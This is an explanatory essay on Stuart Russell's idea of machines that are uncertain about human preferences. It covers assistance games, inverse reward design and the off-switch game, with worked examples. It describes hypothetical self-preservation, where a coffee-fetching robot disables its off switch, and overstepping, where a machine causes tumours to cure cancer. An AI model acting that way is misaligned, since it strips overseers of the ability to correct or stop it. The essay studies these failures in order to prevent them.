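# Humble and altruistic machines: uncertainty about one's own objective, deference to people, and moral uncertainty

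## What would make a machine humble and altruistic?

Researchers in artificial intelligence usually choose an objective for a system and then make the system as good as they can at reaching it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's best-known textbook, thinks this is the wrong way to build machines that may become more capable than people. Since the mid-2010s, he and his colleagues have worked on a design in which the machine's only aim is to bring about what people want, but it starts out not knowing what that is. This uncertainty gives it a reason to watch, ask and accept correction. Russell calls such machines altruistic and humble, in technical senses that differ from the everyday ones.

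### The standard model

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls the usual design the standard model, in which people define an objective and the machine finds actions that it expects will achieve that objective. A route planner, for example, gets a destination and a cost function, such as minutes on the road, and searches for the route that minimizes it. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, gets a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step of its activity, and learns the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. Control engineers, statisticians and economists work the same way, with costs, losses and welfare in place of rewards.

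Behind all of this stands the theory of expected utility. A utility function is a numerical scale of how good each outcome is for someone. Where an action $a$ could lead to several outcomes $s$, its expected utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by probability:

$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, U(s)$$

As Russell tells the history, the seventeenth-century theologian Antoine Arnauld proposed acting on such averages, and Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with an inner quantity, utility, in 1738. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied axioms for consistent preferences. One axiom is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. An agent whose preferences satisfy all the axioms behaves as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

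The theorem puts almost no limit on what that function contains. This is fine for people, who may pursue their own ends. Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* says the mistake is applying the same definition of rationality to machines, which "are not entitled to pursue their own objectives". A machine's objective is only someone's attempt to write down what people want, which they may get wrong.

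### Midas and the off switch

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, got exactly what he asked for, and lost his food, drink and family. In his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) named the misstatement of an objective the King Midas problem. The computer scientist Toby Walsh has since applied the name to badly thought-out prompts in his book *God AI*. *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh and Osborne, 2026) presents an extract from the book.

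An incomplete objective is mostly a nuisance in a weak machine. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that when people are asked what they want from a self-driving car, they will say "collision avoidance". She has often sat in San Francisco traffic behind a car that was avoiding a collision with a plastic bag.

Greater capability makes the same gap worse. Suppose a machine can choose among ten actions. Its designers can check that none of the ten is terrible, whatever they left out of the objective. If the machine can instead choose among a million actions, most of which nobody has thought about, the best of the million will score at least as well on the stated objective as the best of the ten did, but it may do worse on the things the designers omitted. Wherever those things compete with the objective, the machine will give up any amount of them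 for a slightly higher score.

Patching the objective helps only against failures that somebody foresaw. In a lecture covered by Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won't feed you the cat)*, Russell describes a machine tasked with curing cancer that gives everyone tumours to have more chances to find a treatment. A designer who thinks of this can forbid it, but nobody can list in advance all the solutions that a machine more intelligent than its designer might find.

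Russell's main present-day example is the software that selects videos and posts on social media, usually to maximise clicks or viewing time. It can do this by showing people what they like, but also by changing the people themselves, since users with strong and uniform opinions click more predictably. How far this has happened is uncertain. Quanta Magazine refers to research that points to radicalisation, but the only detail it gives is one researcher's account of her own recommendations, and Russell says only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation. The example therefore illustrates an incomplete objective better than it proves a large harm.

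The website AI and Faith quotes Russell as saying that the standard model works if the objective is complete and correct, or if people can easily reset the machine. It worked for so long because researchers in a laboratory could always reset their machines. But a fixed objective can give a machine a reason to prevent this, as Russell explained in 2016 in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* Suppose a robot's sole objective is to fetch coffee. If someone switches it off on the way, it delivers no coffee. So if the robot can reason about its off switch and disable it with little effort, doing so raises the expected utility of its plan. This requires no programmed survival instinct, consciousness or malice. The same argument applies to almost any other goal, except goals that already include shutting down on request and tasks too short for anyone to interrupt.

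Some critics doubt that a machine clever enough to do this could be so obtuse. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense and social judgement, which would temper what a machine did. Russell's argument allows for a machine with common sense. In an interview for 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he imagines people shouting at a machine that it is destroying the world, while the machine carries on because its plan is still the best one for its objective. On this picture, people's wishes are facts about the environment, and they change what the machine does only if its objective gives them weight. Mitchell could still be right that, in practice, systems that understand people also come to share their aims, but nothing in the standard model ensures this.

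### Three principles for designers

Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) sets out the alternative in three principles, which amount to this:

1. The machine has a single objective, to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start it is unsure what those preferences are.
3. Whatever it learns about them comes, in the end, from human behaviour.

"Preferences" covers far more than tastes. *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead*, an online essay on the book, gives a thought experiment in which you could live through two different versions of your life. Afterwards you would know which you preferred, or that you did not mind which. "Behaviour" is also broad. Russell counts commands, requests, permissions, inaction, artefacts and social structures. He also counts books, since most of them record people doing things and other people reacting. A machine can learn from behaviour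 without copying it. In the 2017 talk Russell describes a passport official who takes bribes to pay for his children's schooling. A machine that understood his motive would help with the schooling rather than take bribes itself.

Russell addresses his principles to the people who design machines, whereas the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories carry three laws inside them and obey them. Under those laws a robot must not harm people, must obey them, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. A machine that merely contained the instruction "realise human preferences" would have no way to choose its next action. Designers have to give it some initial probabilities about what people want, a way of revising them, and a way of using them to choose actions. Russell also opposes adding simple rules of obedience. After his talk the host, Chris Anderson, suggested hardwiring a machine to comply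 whenever any human tries to switch it off. Russell called this "a terrible idea" and began his explanation with the example of a self-driving car carrying a five-year-old.

### What the two adjectives mean

"Altruistic" means that the machine gives no weight to its own welfare or survival except to the extent that people value them. Unlike a human altruist, who has interests and sometimes puts them second, Russell's machine has no interests of its own. His essay contrasts it with an employee, whom an employer (the "principal" in economics) must pay or otherwise induce to serve the employer's ends. Russell also finds Asimov's law of self-protection superfluous. As he told 80,000 Hours, a machine should keep itself in working order because a working machine is useful to people, and the aim of serving their preferences already covers that.

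An altruistic machine of this kind can seem unhelpful. Russell says in the same interview that people do not want to lose their own abilities in the long run, so a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie your shoelaces, as a parent eventually does. He also wants the machine to respect everybody's preferences, not only its owner's, and these preferences conflict.

The definition assumes that the machine has no welfare that matters in its own right. Asked about this, Russell conceded that if machines had subjective experience, people might be unable to go ahead with the project. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suggested building machines that are happy whenever they serve. This did not seem right to Russell either, because nobody would accept drugging people into contented servitude.

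A machine is "humble" in Russell's sense if it is uncertain about its objective, whatever its tone. A chatbot may apologise and hedge in every sentence because its training rewarded that, yet have no uncertainty about its objective. A curt machine that states facts flatly could still be humble, as long as it treated what you want as an open question.

Uncertainty about facts is not enough either. Russell recounts that in the 1980s AI researchers accepted that machines cannot be certain of the state of the world or the effects of their actions, and adopted probability theory to cope. They still assumed perfect knowledge of the objective. That assumption makes sense for chess but little sense for recommending a medical treatment, where patients, families, doctors and insurers want different things that nobody has fully specified for the machine. Many reinforcement learning systems cannot even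 represent doubt about their objective. The reward signal shapes their behaviour during training, but Russell points out that the common types hold no description of the objective that they could treat as uncertain.

### An assistant books a hotel

Quanta Magazine illustrates the role of probability with an example from Russell's work, in which a robot called Robbie can book an expensive hotel room for a woman called Harriet. Doing nothing is worth 0 to her. Robbie estimates that the room could be worth anything from −40 to +60, with an average of +10.

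For simplicity, suppose there are only two possibilities. Either Harriet loves comfort and the room is worth +60 to her, or she is saving money and it is worth −40. Robbie's prior, the probabilities it starts with, is one half for each. The expected utility of booking is 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 10, which is more than 0, so Robbie books the room if it has to decide immediately.

Robbie looks up Harriet's last trip and finds she took the cheaper of two rooms. Suppose savers do this 80 per cent of the time and comfort-lovers 20 per cent. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for saving and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for comfort. It then rescales these results to add up to 1. Robbie's posterior, its probabilities after the evidence, is therefore 0.8 for saving and 0.2 for comfort. Booking is now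 worth 0.2 × 60 − 0.8 × 40 = −20, so Robbie doesn't book the room.

If Harriet had taken the more expensive room, the same calculation would have made booking worth +40. Before Robbie looks, the two findings are equally likely, so a decision made after looking is worth (0 + 40) / 2 = 20 on average, compared with 10 for booking without looking. Looking is therefore worth 10 to Harriet, and because Robbie pursues only her payoff, it has that much reason to look. Letting Harriet stop the booking can be valuable for a similar reason, and Russell's argument that an uncertain machine would let people switch it off builds on this idea.

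In this example, humility would make no difference if Robbie could never learn more about Harriet. It might as well replace its two hypotheses with their average, +10, and act like any machine with a fixed objective. Russell concedes this point in general terms in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. But averaging is no longer valid when the machine might receive more evidence about the objective, so for Russell the main difference between the two designs is the flow of information about preferences from people to the machine while it runs.

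Training a language model on human feedback brings in some of that information, earlier and in a different form. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text. They show people pairs of its answers and record which answer each person prefers. Then they train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model until its answers score highly. The objective comes from human behaviour, as Russell's principles require. But in the basic version of the method, the reward model gives each answer a single score, which the language model learns to maximise like any other reward. No step in this procedure has the language model weigh several hypotheses about what people want.

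### From Turing to *Human Compatible*

People have worried about losing control of intelligent machines since the field began. In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, which Russell quotes, Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. On BBC radio the same year, he mentioned a possible safeguard, "turning off the power at strategic moments", which later researchers thought too simple. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, raised the related problem of choosing a machine's purpose in 1960, soon after he had watched a program learn to beat its creator at draughts. He warned that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it is running, they need to be certain beforehand that they have given it the purpose "which we really desire".

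Wiener's warning leaves open how anyone could be sure that a machine has the right purpose. One line of work tried to infer the purpose from what people do. Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning in 1998 and developed it with Andrew Ng in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). The method starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and learns the behaviour. In Russell's example, a robot could learn how much people value coffee by watching somebody's morning routine. Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) gives a rule for choosing actions when an agent does not know its utility function. The agent weights each candidate function by its probability given everything the agent has observed, then takes the action with the highest weighted average utility, as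 Robbie did with two candidates.

Russell came to his own version in 2014. He told Quanta Magazine that he was on the Paris metro, listening to a choral piece by Samuel Barber, when it struck him that the purpose of AI should be the overall quality of human experience. A few months later, while talking with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he saw that inverse reinforcement learning might give a machine a way to know what that was. The principles appeared in Scientific American in 2016, phrased in terms of human "values" and with a remark that the machine may never be completely certain about them. His TED talk a year later added the labels altruism and humility. By 2019 he had replaced "values" with "preferences", perhaps because audiences kept taking "values" to mean morality. In the talk he had already felt the need to say that he meant only what people would prefer their lives to be like.

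Russell has since come to regret using another word, "alignment". In early October 2026, he gave an interview to The Information, published as *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. Days earlier, OpenAI had called off the release of a model that had failed tests of safety and alignment, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). "I think it's about time," Russell said of the decision. A Ukrainian report of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), gives more of his reasoning. He said that he had first used "alignment" for the goals of machines in 2014 and now regretted it, because people take it to mean building machines that match us perfectly and know exactly what we want, which he called unattainable. He also rejected the idea that developers can align a system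 once and then leave it to run by itself, and he called for compulsory state certification of models before release, as for airliners.

This is closer to a restatement of the case against the standard model than to the despair over the whole project that the headline in The Information suggests. Russell had argued for years that nobody can write human objectives down completely and correctly. A machine that had to match them perfectly before it was switched on would face the same obstacle. His own design needs only a prior at the start that leaves room for what people turn out to want, but the machine then has to keep learning while it works.

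## How can a machine's uncertainty about its objective be written down?

Robbie's hotel booking involved one decision and one piece of evidence, but most help takes longer. When two people cook together, they act, watch each other and adjust, so a machine that helps with such a task needs a model of the whole exchange. Russell's group models this exchange as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine work for the same payoff but only the person knows at the start what it is.

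### The assistance game, piece by piece

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the definition that later work builds on. A kitchen example from Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, makes it concrete. Suppose Harriet and Robbie are the cooks. Harriet wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes). People find it hard to spell out what they want, and to imitate this the rules stop her from simply naming the dish. The game has these components:

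- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states of the world, which both players can see. Here a state is the food prepared so far.
- $\mathcal{A}^H$ and $\mathcal{A}^R$ are the actions open to the person and to the machine. At each step, each cook prepares one unit of an ingredient, or nothing.
- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ is the probability that state $s'$ follows when the players take actions $a^H$ and $a^R$ in state $s$.
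- $\Theta$ is the set of things the person might want, and $\theta$ is the one she does want. Only she sees $\theta$. Here it is either "sandwich" or "soup".
- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward, which is the same for both players. They get 1 if they make the meal Harriet wants and 0 otherwise.
- $P_0(s, \theta)$ is the prior over starting states and values of $\theta$. Both players know it.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^t$ times its size.

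In each round the players look at the state, act, and see what the other did. The reward counts for both, but Robbie has to choose its actions from the states and actions it has seen, without looking at the score, which could give $\theta$ away. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best pair of policies is the one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

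Robbie's objective is always Harriet's payoff, and learning changes only Robbie's estimate of it. This avoids a problem with plain inverse reinforcement learning, where a robot that saw how much Harriet values coffee might adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself. Robbie may ask questions and Harriet may explain things without being programmed or told to, because both get a higher payoff when Robbie is better informed.

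*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) described an earlier model, in which a machine helps someone with a hidden goal and fixed habits. The model treats those habits as part of the environment, so the person is not a player in the game. One assistant in the paper watched a computer user click through folders, guessed which folder the user was heading for, and offered shortcuts. This approach can work well, but it misses an important feature of the full game, where the person can change what she does to make herself easier to understand.

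The full game still makes the strong assumptions that Harriet's preferences never change and that she knows them perfectly. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) relaxes the second assumption. The person in its model chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing unfamiliar slot machines, and learns what she likes while the robot tries to help her.

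### From an action to a belief

Robbie's belief $b(\theta)$ gives a probability to each thing Harriet might want. When she takes an action, Robbie updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{P(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(a^H \mid s, \theta')\, b(\theta')}$$

To use this, Robbie needs to know how likely Harriet would be to take that action if she wanted a sandwich, and how likely if she wanted soup. The usual assumption is that she is noisily rational, choosing better options more often than worse ones:

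$$P(a^H \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, a^H; \theta)\big)}{\sum_{a} \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, a; \theta)\big)}$$

Here $Q$ is the total reward she can expect after the action, and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the best action. If $\beta$ is 0, she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, she makes fewer mistakes.

Suppose Robbie initially gives each meal a probability of 50 per cent, $\beta$ is 2, and Harriet has to start with bread, meat or tomatoes. An ingredient is worth 1 if it belongs in the meal she wants and 0 if it would spoil it. If she wants soup, all three ingredients are worth 1, so she picks each with probability 1/3. If she wants a sandwich, bread and meat each have weight $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and tomatoes have weight $e^0 = 1$, so she picks tomatoes by mistake with probability 1/15.8, or about 6 per cent.

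When Harriet picks tomatoes, Robbie's probability for soup rises to 0.333 / (0.333 + 0.063), or 84 per cent. With $\beta = 5$ it would rise to 99 per cent, and with $\beta = 0$ it would stay at 50 per cent, since random choices carry no information. How much Robbie learns therefore depends on its model of Harriet as well as on what she does, and a wrong model will lead it to a wrong belief.

If Harriet had started with bread, the probability that she wanted a sandwich would have risen only to 58 per cent. Making her more rational would barely raise it further. Even if she never made a mistake, she would start with bread half the time when she wanted a sandwich and a third of the time when she wanted soup, so the probability could not exceed 60 per cent.

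### When uncertainty changes nothing

In the hotel example, Robbie's doubt would have made no difference if it could never learn more about Harriet. The same is true in a longer game. Suppose Robbie acts alone from now on and nothing it sees will depend on $\theta$. Its belief $b$ then stays fixed, and the expected value of any plan is

$$\sum_\theta b(\theta)\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t; \theta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \bar R(s_t, a_t)\Big], \qquad \bar R(s,a) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, R(s,a;\theta)$$

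The right-hand side is the value of the same plan for a machine that is certain its reward function is $\bar R$. The two machines rank all plans the same way, so nobody could tell them apart by their behavior.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this for apprenticeship, where a robot first learns from a person and then works alone. In their example, Harriet values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1 - \theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She makes two items, and then Robbie makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she makes two staples, and Robbie takes this to mean only that she prefers staples. It now considers all values of $\theta$ between 0 and ½ equally likely. Their average is ¼, so Robbie makes 90 staples, as it would if it knew that $\theta$ was ¼.

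Averaging $\theta$ works here because the reward is linear in $\theta$. In general, Robbie has to average the reward functions. If Harriet is equally likely to want the room at 18 or 24 degrees, and would be uncomfortable more than a degree away from her choice, setting it to the average of 21 would make her uncomfortable in either case.

The result no longer holds once Robbie can expect more information. If it has to choose before Harriet has made anything, its best option is to make 50 of each, worth 50 on average. If it could learn $\theta$ before starting, it would make 90 of whichever item she clearly preferred and 50 of each only when she was nearly indifferent, for an average of about 68. Robbie should therefore accept any delay that reduces the payoff by less than about 18. But once she has made her two staples, learning $\theta$ exactly would raise the expected payoff only from 67.5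 to about 67.8. Robbie is still uncertain about $\theta$, but the uncertainty hardly affects what it should do, so it has almost no reason to wait.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) treats the general case where an assistant will learn the true reward function at some later time. The best policy then trades off the reward it expects now against its ability to pursue whichever reward function turns out to be correct. Because the assistant expects to learn more, it avoids breaking things it may later need, even if they have no value under its current average over possible reward functions. The off-switch game applies the same reasoning to the case where a person may shut the machine down.

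### Why exact solutions are hard

Harriet chooses her actions based on what she expects Robbie to conclude, and Robbie's conclusions depend in turn on how it expects her to act. Problems where several agents share a payoff but have different information are among the hardest in planning. General methods for solving them can take time that grows as an exponential of an exponential.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that assistance games are easier than this. Their proof uses a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not $\theta$. At each step the coordinator gives Robbie an action and gives Harriet a rule, such as "bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup". The coordinator is the only planner, and $\theta$ is a part of the world that it can't see. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the textbook model for planning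 with hidden facts. The reduction also shows that Robbie can act optimally using only the current state and its current belief about $\theta$, without remembering the history of the game.

Unfortunately, there are many possible rules. The coordinator has $|\mathcal{A}^H|^{|\Theta|} \times |\mathcal{A}^R|$ choices at each step. In the kitchen, with four actions per cook and two recipes, this is 4² × 4 = 64. With ten recipes, it is more than four million.

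Malik and colleagues avoided this explosion. Their method plans backwards from the end of the game, so at each stage it already has Robbie's intended response to anything Harriet might do. Since Harriet knows $\theta$, the method can compute her action for each $\theta$ directly instead of trying every rule. Each step then involves choosing among only Robbie's four actions, and the method found exact solutions several orders of magnitude faster. It also works when Harriet is only noisily rational, whereas the original reduction required her to be perfectly rational.

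Robbie still has to plan for every belief it might come to hold, which takes a lot of computation. Fern and colleagues proved that even their simpler model is PSPACE-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient general method for solving it, even when the effects of every action are known in advance. They also pointed out that the hard cases in the proof are strange, because the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late. In a restricted version of their model, where the person is competent and accepts useful help, a simple short-sighted assistant does nearly as well as one that knows the goal. Its shortfall can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of possible goals.

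Progress since then has come mostly from approximation, as in *AssistanceZero* (2025), and from studying special cases. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first efficient learning algorithms with guarantees for repeated games between the same two players.

The optimal pair of policies also assumes that the two players have agreed on a plan in advance, a difficulty that faster computers wouldn't remove. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program a person to follow her half of the plan, so what a machine should expect real people to do is a separate question.

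### Doing a task and teaching it

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person being watched acts like an expert working alone. If she is making coffee, for example, she makes it efficiently, and the robot works out her goal by watching. But an efficient demonstration is a poor lesson, because it leaves out things a good teacher would show the robot, such as where the spare coffee is and what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hotplate.

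The office supplies example shows why Harriet should depart from expert behaviour. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1. But if she makes two staples here, Robbie will make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, Robbie will conclude that she values them equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on Robbie's. In the optimal solution she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55, whereas an expert working alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

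Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a grid world where some squares were worth more than others. An expert demonstration went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned where that square was but little else. A teaching demonstration visited both valuable areas. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, robots that had seen the teaching demonstrations did better on every measure. The teacher was an algorithm with access to the robot's learning method, so the results are evidence of what good teaching can achieve, but not of whether people teach this way. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed a moderate amount of noise in the teacher's behaviour. A robot that assumes its teacher acts randomly learns nothing, while one that assumes a perfect teacher can't distinguish between the many reward functions that have the same best path.

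### The person who cannot stop the wrong shape

So far the robot has taken every action at face value, even when the person was teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows how badly this can go in a very small game. A person and a robot take turns building a shape from four blocks. I will call the two possible shapes "wide" and "tall", but these names refer only to what remains to be done.

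Once two blocks are stacked, the wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

Suppose the person wants the wide shape, and the robot's prior for it is $b$. She puts her block at the side. Someone who wanted the wide shape would always do this. Someone who wanted the tall shape and gave no thought to the robot would do it half the time, since either place is fine. By Bayes' rule, the robot's new probability for the wide shape is

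$$\frac{b \times 1}{b \times 1 + (1-b) \times \tfrac12} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

This is the highest value it can reach, however rational the robot takes her to be. If $b$ is below 1/3, the result is below ½, so the robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she puts her own block on top instead, the robot becomes sure that she wants the tall shape and adds the missing side block. Neither of her moves can correct the robot, so she gets the wrong shape even though the robot shares her payoff exactly and has no wish to resist her.

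A robot that expects teaching escapes this limit. It assumes that the person chooses her move by predicting how a literal-minded, slightly erratic robot would respond. Suppose $b = 0.2$, and each correct block scores +1 and each wrong one −1. With a moderate amount of noise, the literal robot would add a side block about 34 per cent of the time after a side block and about 88 per cent of the time after a top block. Someone who wants the tall shape expects 1.76 from starting on top and 1.32 from starting at the side, so she starts on top. Someone who wants the wide shape expects 0.68 from the side and −0.24 from the top, so she starts at the side. Because the two goals lead to different moves, the probability that a side block means "wide" approaches 1 as the person's assumed rationality grows, for any prior that did not rule that shape out.

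The imagined robot has to be noisy for the person's choice to convey information. A perfectly predictable literal robot would complete the tall shape after either move, so she would have no reason to prefer one move to the other. When the imagined robot is only very slightly noisy, the difference between the moves is tiny, and the person has to be extremely rational to act on it.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution to the whole game under two main conditions. Each possible goal must have best teaching moves that it shares with no other goal, and making such a move must let the pair do as well as they could if the robot already knew the goal. The proof also takes the limit in which both players are perfectly rational. The block game meets these conditions, but the office supplies example does not, because three possible actions can't identify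 every value of $\theta$ and teaching sometimes gives Harriet a slightly worse result. Where the conditions hold, the solution takes little computation, but it has so far been demonstrated only in the two-shape game.

A robot that expects to be taught can also misread people who aren't teaching. Someone who wants the tall shape might put her block at the side without thinking about the robot. The literal robot with $b = 0.2$ would finish the tall shape correctly, while the robot that expects teaching would take her move as a signal and build the wide one. Lazarski and Fisac reply that their robot responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over the outcome. This is true for people who know how the robot will interpret them, but for others it depends on whether they happen to act like teachers.

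### A stated objective as evidence

People also communicate what they want by writing down an objective. In the standard model, the machine treats the written objective as the definition of what they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the machine should treat it as one more piece of evidence about what the designer meant.

In one example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping to dirt paths and off the grass. She tests her reward function on maps that contain only these kinds of terrain. The robot later encounters lava, which she never considered. Her reward function gives lava some arbitrary value, so a robot that follows it literally may drive into the lava.

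The method assumes that designers tend to choose reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. If $r^*$ is the true reward function, $\tilde r$ the stated one and $\tilde M$ the training environment, then

$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[r^*(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\tilde r, \tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

The expectation is the true reward a robot would collect in training by following the stated function, where $\xi$ is its path and $\pi$ describes how it chooses paths. Bayes' rule then turns this into a belief about $r^*$. There was no lava in training, so a true reward function that penalises lava heavily explains the designer's choice just as well as one that ignores it. The robot therefore learns a lot about grass but nothing about lava. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the designer is assumed to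 know the true reward function implicitly, even though she can't write it down.

Because of the averaging result, uncertainty about the reward isn't enough to keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose that lava is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, and that taking a detour around it reduces the reward by 3. The average value of lava is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this and had their robot draw a sample of possible reward functions from its belief, then choose the path with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. Their robot takes the detour because of this extra rule, which departs from maximising expected utility.

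In simulations on small grid maps, with lava on 5 per cent of the test squares, a robot using the method reliably avoided lava when it had a separate indicator for each terrain. The method also worked when the robot had only 50 raw sensor measurements and no lava indicator. It did worse when the designer's reward depended on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets. The method then had to infer a reward from behaviour that depended on the classifier's labels. Those labels are not a linear function of the sensor measurements, so it was harder to find a linear reward function that matched the behaviour and to work out how uncertain to be about that function.

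A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids good surprises, so it would walk around an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason that it walks around lava. Its behaviour also depends on where the designers set zero on the reward scale, which makes no difference to a robot that maximises expected reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer further questions. If the robot can ask, it can expect to learn more, so maximising ordinary expected utility gives it a reason to stop at the edge of the lava.

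### Learning and acting in one policy

Training a language model on human feedback splits learning and acting into two stages. In 2020, Rohin Shah and colleagues argued for combining them in a single policy, as the assistance game does. According to *Benefits and Shortcomings of Assistance*, a University of Cambridge talk abstract, the technique treats the person as part of the environment and the true reward function as a hidden fact about that environment, so that one policy both infers what the person wants and acts on it.

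A robot that uses a single policy for learning and acting can plan around what it will learn later. Suppose Harriet is out and Robbie wants to start cooking. If Robbie learns and acts in two separate stages, it either acts on its average estimate of what she wants, and may start on the tomatoes, or keeps learning and does nothing useful until she gets back. With a single policy, it sees that both recipes need one unit of bread and one of meat, so it prepares those and waits to ask her about the tomatoes. It asks only about things that affect what it will do next, so it never asks about meals for which it has no ingredients. If she picks up a tomato before it can ask, it treats that as an answer.

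Shah's dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, treats the condition in which a robot finds its surroundings as evidence of what people want. The people living there have already partly arranged things to suit themselves. If the shoes are in a neat row by the door, somebody probably wants them there. A robot that optimised only the preferences it inferred from this evidence would try to leave everything as it was. In an assistance game, the same evidence only shapes the robot's starting belief about those preferences, which later interaction can revise.

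Combining the stages makes the computation harder, since the machine has to plan over all the beliefs it might later hold. It also makes the machine rely more on its model of the person. Robbie leaves the tomatoes alone because it expects Harriet to come home and tell it something useful. If she never answers, it has waited for nothing, and if it wrongly expects her to say nothing useful, it goes back to acting on the average.

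## Why would an uncertain machine let itself be switched off?

The coffee-fetching robot had a reason to disable its off switch because its objective was fixed. A machine that wants whatever Harriet wants, without knowing what that is, can have a reason to leave the switch working, because if she reaches for it, she probably knows something about the plan that the machine doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this idea as a small assistance game and works out when it holds.

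### Propose the action and wait

Take the hotel booking again. The room is worth some amount $U$ to Harriet, which may be negative. She knows $U$, while Robbie has only a belief about it. Robbie moves first and has three options:

- It can book the room at once, for a payoff of $U$.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can propose the booking and wait. Harriet then either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of $U$, or switches Robbie off, for a payoff of 0.

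The first option covers every way of getting past her, including disabling the switch.

Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that Harriet lets the booking go ahead when it is worth $U$ to her. Waiting is then worth $\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]$ on average, and Robbie's incentive to wait is the amount by which this beats the better of the other two options:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\big(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\big)$$

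Suppose first that Harriet is rational, so she allows the booking if $U$ is positive and stops it if $U$ is negative. Then $\pi(U)\,U$ is always the larger of $U$ and 0, so its average is at least $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and at least 0. The incentive to wait is therefore never negative.

Its size is easy to work out. Waiting beats acting by the harm that Harriet would prevent, and it beats switching off by the benefit that she would allow. The incentive is the smaller of these:

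$$\Delta = \min\big\{P(U<0)\,\mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0],\;\; P(U>0)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\big\}$$

Both quantities are above 0 as long as Robbie thinks the booking could turn out either good or bad for her. Waiting is then strictly better than either alternative, even if Robbie is 99 per cent sure she will like the room. Robbie has no reason to switch itself off either, so the theorem doesn't just describe a machine that wants to shut down.

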